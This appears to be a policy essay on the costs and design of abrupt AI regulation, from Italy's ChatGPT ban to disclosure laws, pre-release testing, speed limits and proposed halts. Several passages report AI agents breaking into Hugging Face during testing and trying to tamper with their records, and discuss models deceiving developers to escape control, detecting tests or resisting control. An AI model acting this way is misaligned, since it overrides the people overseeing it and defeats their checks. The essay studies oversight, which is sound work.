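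Italy had a small test of abrupt AI regulation in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable there for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data to train its models. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used hourly records from more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian output with the change elsewhere to cancel out anything that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

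People recovered partly by getting around the ban. Daily data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship. Kreitmeir and Raschky think that searching for a way around the ban itself disrupted work. That would help explain a fall that is otherwise surprisingly large for a four-month-old product.

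A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found a smaller but longer effect. It compared Italian open-source developers with similar developers elsewhere and found that the Italians' productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. The two results may be closer than they look, because losing half of two days' output is the same as losing one day, or about 5% of a month with 20 working days. But the samples and measures differ, so the match could be a coincidence.

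Italian programmers still had other AI tools during the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which also studied the ban, therefore estimates the effect of losing ChatGPT, not of losing all AI programming tools. Even so, some Italians complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine.

Italy's ChatGPT ban suggests that removing one AI product may do little lasting harm, because people switched quickly and suffered no lasting loss of productivity. It is a much weaker guide to the effects of banning AI in general today. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, too short a time for any Italian firm to rebuild its business around it, whereas AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A programmer can also set up a workaround in an afternoon, but a hospital or bank can't run its systems on an illegal connection.

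### Countries that sell the chips or borrow the models

American AI regulation would impose costs on some people who cannot vote in American elections. Taiwan and South Korea account for 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, according to *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향* (Kim, 2026), a Korean report on the IMF's October forecasts. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). A decision in Washington or Beijing could therefore leave factories in Taiwan without work.

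| | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Trade and investment income surplus in 2026 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 10.7% | 4.3% | 22.0% |
| South Korea | 3.3% | 2.8% | 18.8% |

These forecasts already include some slowing of the AI boom. Taiwan's growth is forecast to fall by more than half in 2027 without any new restriction, although a rate as fast as 10.7% would probably slow anyway. South Korea holds a similar position in the supply chain, but its growth is forecast to hardly slow, so a country's share of the chip trade is only a rough guide to how much it would suffer.

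The IMF expects a sudden loss of confidence in AI to spread in three ways, according to Kim. Foreign customers would buy less technology, investors would put less money into the countries that make it, and people who own shares abroad would lose wealth. A strict American rule could have the same effects. Other countries would escape most of this direct damage, but they might also gain little from the boom. The IMF found that 32 economies now produce 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in its April report.

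Dependence on foreign models carries a separate risk, which varies with how a country gets them. A hospital that uses an American model over the internet could lose access the same day if the US government restricted exports or the company withdrew. A firm that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides, so its greater risk is a ban by its own government.

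Some American politicians want such a ban. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

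A firm that uses a model for ordinary office work probably wouldn't need "years" to replace it. The best American open model is about six months behind the best closed ones, and a firm can often change models with modest effort. Switching will take much longer if the firm has trained the model on its own data, built other software around it, or must prove to a regulator that the replacement is safe. The chairs want the government to act now, which gives them a reason to stress how hard removal would be. But a ban limited to federal contracts and critical infrastructure would cost less than a general one, and less still if it came before many contractors had adopted the models.

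### What the rule restricts

The cost of abrupt regulation depends mostly on what is restricted. Existing services can keep running under a limit on training, while a ban on a deployed system takes it away from the people using it.

| Restriction | What stops at first | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training larger models | The next generation of models | Developers, their investors, and chip makers |
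| Freeze on permits for data centres | Projects without a permit | Builders and equipment makers, then AI customers if computing becomes scarce |
| Ban on a deployed system | The service itself | Its users and their customers or patients |
| Ban on foreign models | Services built on those models | Firms that chose them because they were cheap |
| Tax on automation or a minimum staffing rule | Nothing | Employers, then their customers through higher prices |

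Taxes and staffing rules act slowly because employers respond to them mainly when they next decide whether to automate. They therefore work poorly in an emergency but can help keep the queue for retraining short. A staffing rule could still be abrupt if it required a firm to rehire people it had dismissed.

Even very strict limits on training can spare existing services. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. The institute believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would let people keep using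 today's AI and make exceptions for safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The proposed agreement would still disrupt some existing users. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A company that runs an open model on its own servers might have to move those servers and accept inspectors. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, so systems that people already use would improve much more slowly.

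Investors would lose far more than users would. Much of an AI company's share price reflects products it hasn't made yet, and a halt lasting decades would make most of those products impossible. Demand for chips would fall too, though not to zero, since running a model for millions of customers also takes a lot of computing. People who think a halt would prevent human extinction will accept these losses, but protecting jobs is not a good reason to accept them, because a limit on training does nothing to protect the jobs that existing models can already replace.

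### Too big to regulate

The 2008 financial crisis shows what can happen when carrying out a government's threats would do too much damage. In September 2008 the American authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. A day later they rescued the insurer AIG, because they feared what its failure would do to everybody who had dealt with it. Congress then authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. Lenders learned that the government would probably save the largest institutions. Size therefore became an advantage in itself, because a bank can borrow more cheaply when lenders expect the government to save it.

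An AI company could gain a similar advantage without being close to bankruptcy, because officials would hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks relied on. The company would therefore have a reason to make itself hard to remove, for example by offering public services low prices or making their data difficult to move. The disruption cost D in the earlier worked example could then grow larger than the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

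Suppose a dangerous system would do 100 units of harm and an abrupt ban would cost 10 units today, but the cost doubles every year as more firms come to rely on the system. The ban would cost 80 after three years and 160 after four, so a government that waits four years will rationally do nothing, because the ban would cost more than the harm it prevents. Now suppose that careful design cuts the cost of the rule by three-quarters. The cost then starts at 2.5, reaches 80 after five years and passes 100 in the sixth, which gives the government only two more years to act. If the cost grew by 20% a year instead of doubling, the same improvement would give it between seven and eight more years.

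Dependence on AI gives a government reason both to be careful today and to avoid delay. The case against delay is stronger the faster dependence is growing, which nobody measures well. It is also stronger for some rules than for others. A limit on training might never disrupt the public as much as a ban on deployed systems, because nobody's claims or hospital appointments depend on a model that doesn't exist yet.

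Closing an AI company could be less disruptive than a bank failure in one way. The money a failed bank owes is gone or frozen, but a closed AI company's model still works, and somebody else could run it on the same computers. The government could therefore punish or even shut down a developer without switching off the service, provided it had arranged beforehand who would take over and on what terms. Large banks now have to write such plans for their own failure, known as living wills, and an AI company that supplies essential services could write one too.

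The banking reforms came only after the crisis, and they didn't make the banks small. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, is much bigger now than it was in 2008. Economies depended on the banks too much for regulators to close them or change the rules suddenly, but regulators could still tighten the rules gradually. In 2010 they agreed that banks must fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and they raised the required level in steps between 2013 and 2019.

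### Making a rule cheaper to introduce

Advance notice is the simplest way to reduce the damage. If the insurer in the earlier example had four months' warning, it could train 40 people before the ban began. It would then be short of 40 people in the first month, 30 in the second, and so on, creating a backlog of 100 person-months of work instead of 360. Four months is half the time the insurer needs to recruit everyone, but it removes 72% of the backlog because it avoids the months with the largest shortages.

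Advance notice helps shareholders much less. A law passed today that takes effect in 2029 lowers expected profits for 2029, so share prices fall today. The November fall shows how quickly investors can react to restrictions that nobody has drafted. Notice can still prevent further waste, since a company that knows a limit is coming won't sign a 30-year lease on a building it won't be able to use. A government that judges a phase-in by the stock market's first reaction might therefore abandon a rule that would have spared firms and patients most of the damage.

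Companies can also use the notice period to do more of what the rule will forbid. If a cap on training begins in a year, every developer has a reason to start its largest run before then. A government can avoid this by freezing training at the current scale on the day it announces the rule, then phasing in tighter limits later. Companies have less to gain from such a rush when a rule covers deployed systems, so long notice is safer there.

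A phase-in spreads the change over time and lets officials learn from the first steps. For example, a staffing rule might require people to check 5% of automated insurance decisions in the first year and 20% in the fourth. But a schedule is only useful if firms expect the government to keep to it. If the government keeps postponing the next step, as the European Union has done with parts of its AI Act, firms that prepared on time will have wasted money, and others will learn to put off preparing.

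Exempting existing uses protects the people who rely on them, but it also protects old systems that may be worse than new ones. American clean-air law set strict standards for new coal-fired power stations in the 1970s but largely exempted old ones, and owners kept many of those running for decades. An exemption for AI systems should therefore have an end date. It should also exclude major upgrades, or a company could put a far more capable model into an exempt product and keep the exemption.

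Fallback capacity, meaning another way to do the work, is expensive if it consists of people. Suppose the insurer keeps 50 claims handlers instead of 20, each costing $50,000 a year. The extra 30 cost $1.5 million a year. In an overnight ban, they would reduce the backlog from 360 person-months of work to 150, a saving of 17.5 person-years. If the chance of such a ban is 5% each year, the extra staff are worth their cost only if undone work costs society at least about 34 times what it costs to do. That is very unlikely for ordinary insurance claims but quite possible for an emergency room or a power grid.

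Most organisations would need only a cheaper fallback, such as a second supplier whose model they test regularly. This would have been enough in Italy, where the ban removed one company's product. A second supplier would not help if the rule covered every supplier or if both models had the same flaw, so the most important services would also need some trained staff and a practised routine for working without AI.

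When a danger is urgent, such as a model helping people break into banks, officials can't give the model's users a year to adjust. They can still limit the economic damage by restricting as little as possible, for example by stopping further training or blocking the model's access to hacking tools while it continues to answer insurance customers. But they can do this quickly only if the developer has already built a way to switch off one function without the others. A rule requiring developers to do so would cost little to introduce now.

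## Which rules for developers to enact first and which to hold ready

A government that may one day need to restrain AI developers severely can begin with light rules. Its options, roughly from mildest to most severe, are to make developers disclose what they are doing, have outsiders test models and block the dangerous ones, limit the pace of development, or halt it. By December 2026, American states had passed disclosure laws. The European Union had gone further by empowering its Commission to require a developer to withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. No government had enacted a limit on the pace of development or a halt.

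### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, work in much the same way. The table, which draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, compares the three state measures with the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June 2026.

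| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months |

Disclosure rules require less evidence to justify than the other rules because their purpose is to collect evidence. Amodei explains that Anthropic supported such laws in 2025 so that legislators could later use the disclosures to write narrow laws against specific dangers. Disclosure rules are also quick to set up, and if the dangers never appear, the main downside is that companies did some unnecessary paperwork.

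But a company can comply without disclosing much. Legal researcher Charlie Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI meets California's requirements with a minimal plan that describes its precautions only in general terms. He writes that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

About half a year after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which exposed another gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws define most reportable incidents by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to escape control. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report a break-in that injured nobody, unless the agents' attempt to tamper with their records counted as deception. OpenAI has since called for a law requiring developers to promptly notify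 any organisation whose security their models breach.

California's legislators had evidently pictured a different kind of accident. Ball expects early rules to contain mistakes like this, but legislators can correct this one without much disruption because no company has built its business around the definition of an incident.

Audits are harder to get right. Under the Illinois law, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and the law requires only generally accepted standards and "demonstrated competence". Bullock expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble. The federal draft would address this by licensing auditors, setting conflict-of-interest rules and letting the government revoke licences.

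### Outside tests and the power to block a release

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed that qualified outsiders test each model above a certain size for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. It could use this power only for those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

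The evidence for the four risks is uneven. Amodei bases his case mainly on Claude Mythos Preview, which demonstrated dangerous hacking ability. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and loss of control not long after. For those risks, his proposal is partly a precaution. It is easier to justify requiring a test as a precaution than imposing a ban, because the developer loses only time and money if the test finds nothing.

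The American government has already blocked an AI model without having a testing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing system, which officials improvised from legally doubtful powers without giving the company due process.

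Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued new laws are unnecessary because the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. The Fable order suggests that he is at least partly right about that power. But having the power weakens the case against a testing law, since a government that will block models anyway might as well base those decisions on tests, with a published standard and a right of appeal.

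Good testing requires secure computers, rules for handling trade secrets and people who understand the models, and Bullock thinks the government can't acquire these in days or even months. The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates models, $100 million a year and the power to write rules. Developers would have to hire licensed auditors within a year of enactment. On 25 June, a House committee advanced a separate bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

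The draft does not include Amodei's proposed power to block a release. Bullock notes that the government could penalise a developer that failed to hire an auditor, but it isn't clear what would happen to one that hired an auditor, learned that its precautions were inadequate and did nothing. Fines of $1 million a day may also be too small, since a company that expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model would make more by releasing it and paying the fines.

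Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of tester in July 2026, modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The new body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Companies would pay for it, and technical experts would staff it under the government's supervision, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

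Industry funding would help the body compete for staff and buy enough computing power for large tests, but it would also make the testers depend on the companies they test. In *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術*, 葉 (2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Gartner thought self-regulation couldn't work because companies must put their shareholders first. A strategist at a software company, cited in the same article, expected the members' views to dominate the standards but still preferred imperfect standards soon to perfect ones late.

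A third commentator suggested a better precedent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American utilities founded it within nine months of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its members inspect one another's plants. The utilities had a strong reason to be strict, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies share that interest to some extent. But most utilities were regional monopolies that lost nothing when a neighbour ran well. AI companies take customers from one another, so they have more reason to be lenient with themselves or unfair to a rival.

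OpenAI moved towards supporting binding rules in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. The company also endorsed four California bills that were awaiting the governor's decision. Two dealt with independent assessors and AI auditors, one with children's use of chatbots, and one with screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

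Both companies have something to gain, because a law that binds every leading developer would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone, and one national standard is cheaper to follow than several state ones. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would spare small competitors. But OpenAI's president is a donor to Leading the Future, which campaigned against supporters of state rules, so it is reasonable to judge the company by which bills it supports once they have a chance of passing.

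People who find testing too strict often trust the companies more than the government. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and should slow down on their own if they want to. Scher and colleagues object that testing is not strict enough. They argue that no test could establish that a superintelligence was safe, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align one.

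A more immediate problem is that developers begin using a model internally before the pre-release test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a power to block public releases would not have stopped them. The law should therefore require testing before a developer gives a new model broad access to the developer's own systems. OpenAI introduced a check of this kind for its Astra model, which suggests the requirement is practical.

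### Limits on the pace of development

A speed limit would apply even to a model that had passed every test. It is meant to keep development slow enough for the people responsible to understand and supervise it. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes this concern more serious than it was a year ago, but the estimate doesn't show what speed would be safe.

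Several company leaders have endorsed the idea in general terms. Lehane wants governments to agree on "shared safety bars" that determine when development should slow or stop. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and Amodei has suggested making that wait a legal requirement.

A fixed wait restrains development more as development gets faster. If a new generation of models takes 60 days to produce, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 74 days, and the developer produces 19% fewer generations a year than it would without the wait. If AI researchers cut the 60 days to 10, the same wait stretches the cycle to 24 days, and the developer produces 58% fewer. However fast the AI became, a developer could never produce more than 26 generations a year. Legislators could therefore adopt the wait without predicting how fast AI will progress.

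A waiting period is hard to apply because officials must decide what counts as a new model. A developer could avoid the wait by training one model continuously, or could make each new model a much bigger improvement over the last. Officials would need a measure of how much a model had improved, and no government has one yet. The wait would also be of little use unless somebody used it to test the model.

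For these reasons, a speed limit is better held in reserve than imposed immediately. A legislature could create the power now, require developers to report the data officials would need, and apply the limit only if a trigger is met.

Congress could also immediately exempt government-approved pauses in AI development from antitrust law. Without an exemption, competitors that agree to slow down may break the law, because their agreement limits what they offer customers. Congress made a similar exception in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The June draft would extend that act through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An exemption for pauses would not force companies to do anything, but the government would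 have to supervise the agreements closely to prevent companies from using a "safety pause" to keep prices up.

### A halt

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

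The bill defines superintelligence very broadly. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. A court might well find that models already on sale meet the bill's definition. Since the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, a ban on a future technology could become an abrupt ban on products that millions of people use. The sponsors could fix this by raising the level of performance the definition requires.

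The pause also has no fixed length. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the AI department took as long to issue its rules and the bill became law in March 2027, the pause would last until about September 2029. A president could extend it by not finishing the rules, or end it early by issuing weak ones.

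A halt in one country would also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. It would probably take less time today, since the best Chinese open model is three months behind. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

Their draft agreement therefore goes well beyond a ban on large training runs. The United States and China would lead an executive council and invite other countries to join. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to large groups of them. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands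 of people can do such research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Members would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could go on to disrupt the forbidden projects.

The case for these measures depends on how large the possible loss is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an outcome at least that bad at 10% or more. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or who doubts that a halt would prevent the outcome, will be more concerned about lost medicines and slower growth. No existing test can show which view is right.

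Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. As algorithms improve and chips spread, inspectors will find it harder to detect a forbidden project. A halt may therefore become easier to pass and harder to enforce at the same time, which is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma.

The plan's register of large groups of AI chips, listing their owners and locations, is worth starting early even for people who oppose a halt, because it would not stop anyone from using the chips. Governments would need it to enforce a speed limit, find a company that was evading tests, or verify an agreement with China.

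### Europe acted early

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, so it barely covered models with many possible uses. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations were scheduled to take effect in stages over three years.

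| Rules | Original date | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and some countries hadn't yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Businesses and several governments had also complained that the Act would leave Europe further behind the United States and China.

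The original proposal supports Ball's warning that early rules assume the wrong technology. But legislators noticed in time to change the text, and the added rules for frontier developers took effect on schedule. The delay affected the rules for uses of AI, the oldest part of the plan. Those rules cover thousands of companies in many industries and need detailed standards for each industry. The frontier rules cover only a few developers, and experts wrote the accompanying code of practice in less than a year.

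A government should therefore expect to introduce rules for a handful of laboratories much faster than rules for every employer that uses AI. It should also define duties before announcing when they take effect. Europe's frontier AI rules are still too new to judge by their results, because the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026.

### Congress waited

California tried a stricter bill before it settled for disclosure. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that also applies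 only to the largest models. His objection to that limit still applies, but it matters less when a developer covered by mistake only has to write an unnecessary report.

Much of Congress's effort on AI went to preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans later dropped another attempt at preemption from a defence bill after a backlash that included state legislators, parents and unions, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Neither measure would have replaced the state laws it blocked with federal safety rules.

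The draft from Obernolte and Trahan would set federal disclosure and auditing rules and, in exchange, bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State laws on how people use AI would remain in force. Brad Carson, who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum standard set by the states into a maximum. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

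The scope of the preemption matters more than how long it lasts. Bullock would accept a trade in which Congress replaced only the three state frontier laws with stronger federal ones. But he thinks courts would read the draft as preempting more than those three laws, so he considers it harmful on balance as written. Training and use are hard to separate, since a law protecting children from chatbots, for example, might require a developer to train the model differently.

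Three years is also a long time in this field. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, states could not respond to a new danger in the development of models until mid-2030, later than every date the AI Futures Project's methods give for a superhuman AI researcher. A shorter period would do the companies little harm, since Congress could renew it.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It would require audits and incident reports and set heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Other members of Congress proposed having the Energy Department test advanced models, or letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In mid-September, none of these bills had enough support to reach a vote.

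President Trump can veto whatever the new Democratic Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects that only light regulation could survive and welcomes this. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Bills that haven't passed by early January lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban would have to reintroduce them.

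Waiting helped because states tried out the rules first, and Bullock notes that the federal draft copies some of California's disclosure provisions almost word for word. States could do this only because the Senate had refused to stop them. The drawback of waiting became clear in June, when the government wanted to restrain a model and had no suitable law.

### How to write a safety trigger

A trigger lets a legislature pass a strict rule before it is needed and leave it dormant. To take an example with invented numbers, a speed limit on automated research might require a licensed evaluator to test each large developer's best internal model every three months on a secret set of research tasks. If the model completed half of the tasks that would take a skilled researcher a week, the developer would have to wait 30 days before using any new model to improve later ones. The wait would apply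 to each new model until the developer passed an inspection of its safeguards, and the rule would lapse after two years unless legislators renewed it.

The evaluator should measure the dangerous ability as directly as possible. The usual substitute, the amount of computation used in training, is easy to check but goes out of date. The June draft sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and officials would first recommend changes to its key definitions by January 2028. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a developer could by then match the ability of a model that needed 10^26 operations in June 2026 with less than a fifth as much computation, and the new model would fall outside the law. The threshold can also cover too many systems, because as chips get cheaper, more companies will use 10^26 operations to train systems that are no longer remarkable.

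Computation is still useful for deciding which developers to test, provided that officials can lower the threshold quickly. Revenue is a worse criterion. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, covers only developers with revenue above $50 million. This would exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors to build superintelligence but had not yet sold anything.

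The developer shouldn't certify its own results. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold without recognising it. A political appointee who doubts the danger might never declare that a trigger had been met, and Bullock observes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. It would be safer to assign evaluators to developers at random, pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry, and have the restriction start automatically when they report that the trigger has been met.

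Automatic restrictions will sometimes stop safe models. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 4.75 safe ones on average, so about half of the models it stops will be harmless. If the law required two positive tests with independent errors, only about 0.2 safe models would be stopped, but nearly one dangerous model in five would get through. A sensible compromise is a short delay after the first positive result and a long one after the second. These numbers get worse if models can tell when someone is testing them.

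The end of a restriction needs as much thought as its start. A fixed end date is simple, but it could arrive when the danger is greatest. The Sanders and Casar pause would end when officials had finished their rules, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem. Scher and colleagues would lift their halt only after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years, among other conditions. That is the most logical test for anyone who shares their fears, but the restriction could become permanent if nobody ever proves AI safe.

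In general, severe rules should probably expire unless they are renewed by a vote, because this forces their supporters to make the case again with newer evidence. Reporting duties shouldn't expire, because the government could then lose its information shortly before deciding whether to renew the other rules.

### When political will appears

Legislators rarely pass strict rules because of a forecast. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, and in *Automation and Its Discontents* they compare two events that might change legislators' minds, accidents and mass job losses. They begin with a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggest that campaigners should use accidents to win support for a ban instead of trying to prevent accidents.

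Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one may come too late. There may also be no useful warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. And it is hard to defend letting people be harmed for the sake of a law that may never pass.

The events of 2026 suggest that accidents can prompt lawmakers to act more easily than this implies, even when nobody dies. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos motivated her to support a federal bill. On 23 July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add rules on containing models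 to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

But by December, Congress had passed none of the bills that these incidents prompted. The incidents also drew attention to the kind of accident that had just happened, and the next one may be different. For example, a rule on containment would not stop a criminal from using a properly released model to make a weapon.

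Sterri and Skjelbred put more hope in anger over jobs. If AI displaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses might join forces and demand a freeze. Their argument depends on speed because people who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves, and governments can calm them with small concessions. An uncomfortable consequence is that, in the short run, the strategy might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures such as a basic income, which would reduce the hardship of losing a job.

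They concede that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring an authoritarian government to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan would also sacrifice a fairly certain benefit, the support that displaced workers need, for an uncertain one. It might even fail if people found out about it, because few workers would follow campaigners who had helped put them out of work.

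They answer the objection that unrest would come too late by arguing that investors need profits. Laboratories must sell AI widely to pay for the next models, so job losses should arrive before the most dangerous systems do. But investors have so far been willing to pay years in advance, and the labour data show little displacement even though AI already does a growing share of AI research. In 2026, at least, the danger from hacking became visible before any large loss of jobs.

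Anger over jobs may also lead to the wrong rule. Amodei sees hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic worries. Rejecting a data centre may slow construction in one county, but it doesn't give voters income support or make the developer test its models more carefully, and the developer can build elsewhere.

Whichever event comes first, legislators will probably have little time to act on it and will use whatever text is available. A bill that its sponsors have already negotiated, with narrow definitions and an expiry clause, is more likely to be sensible than one they write in two weeks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the disagreements holding up AI laws are often about definitions and scope. Legislators can settle many of these before an emergency.
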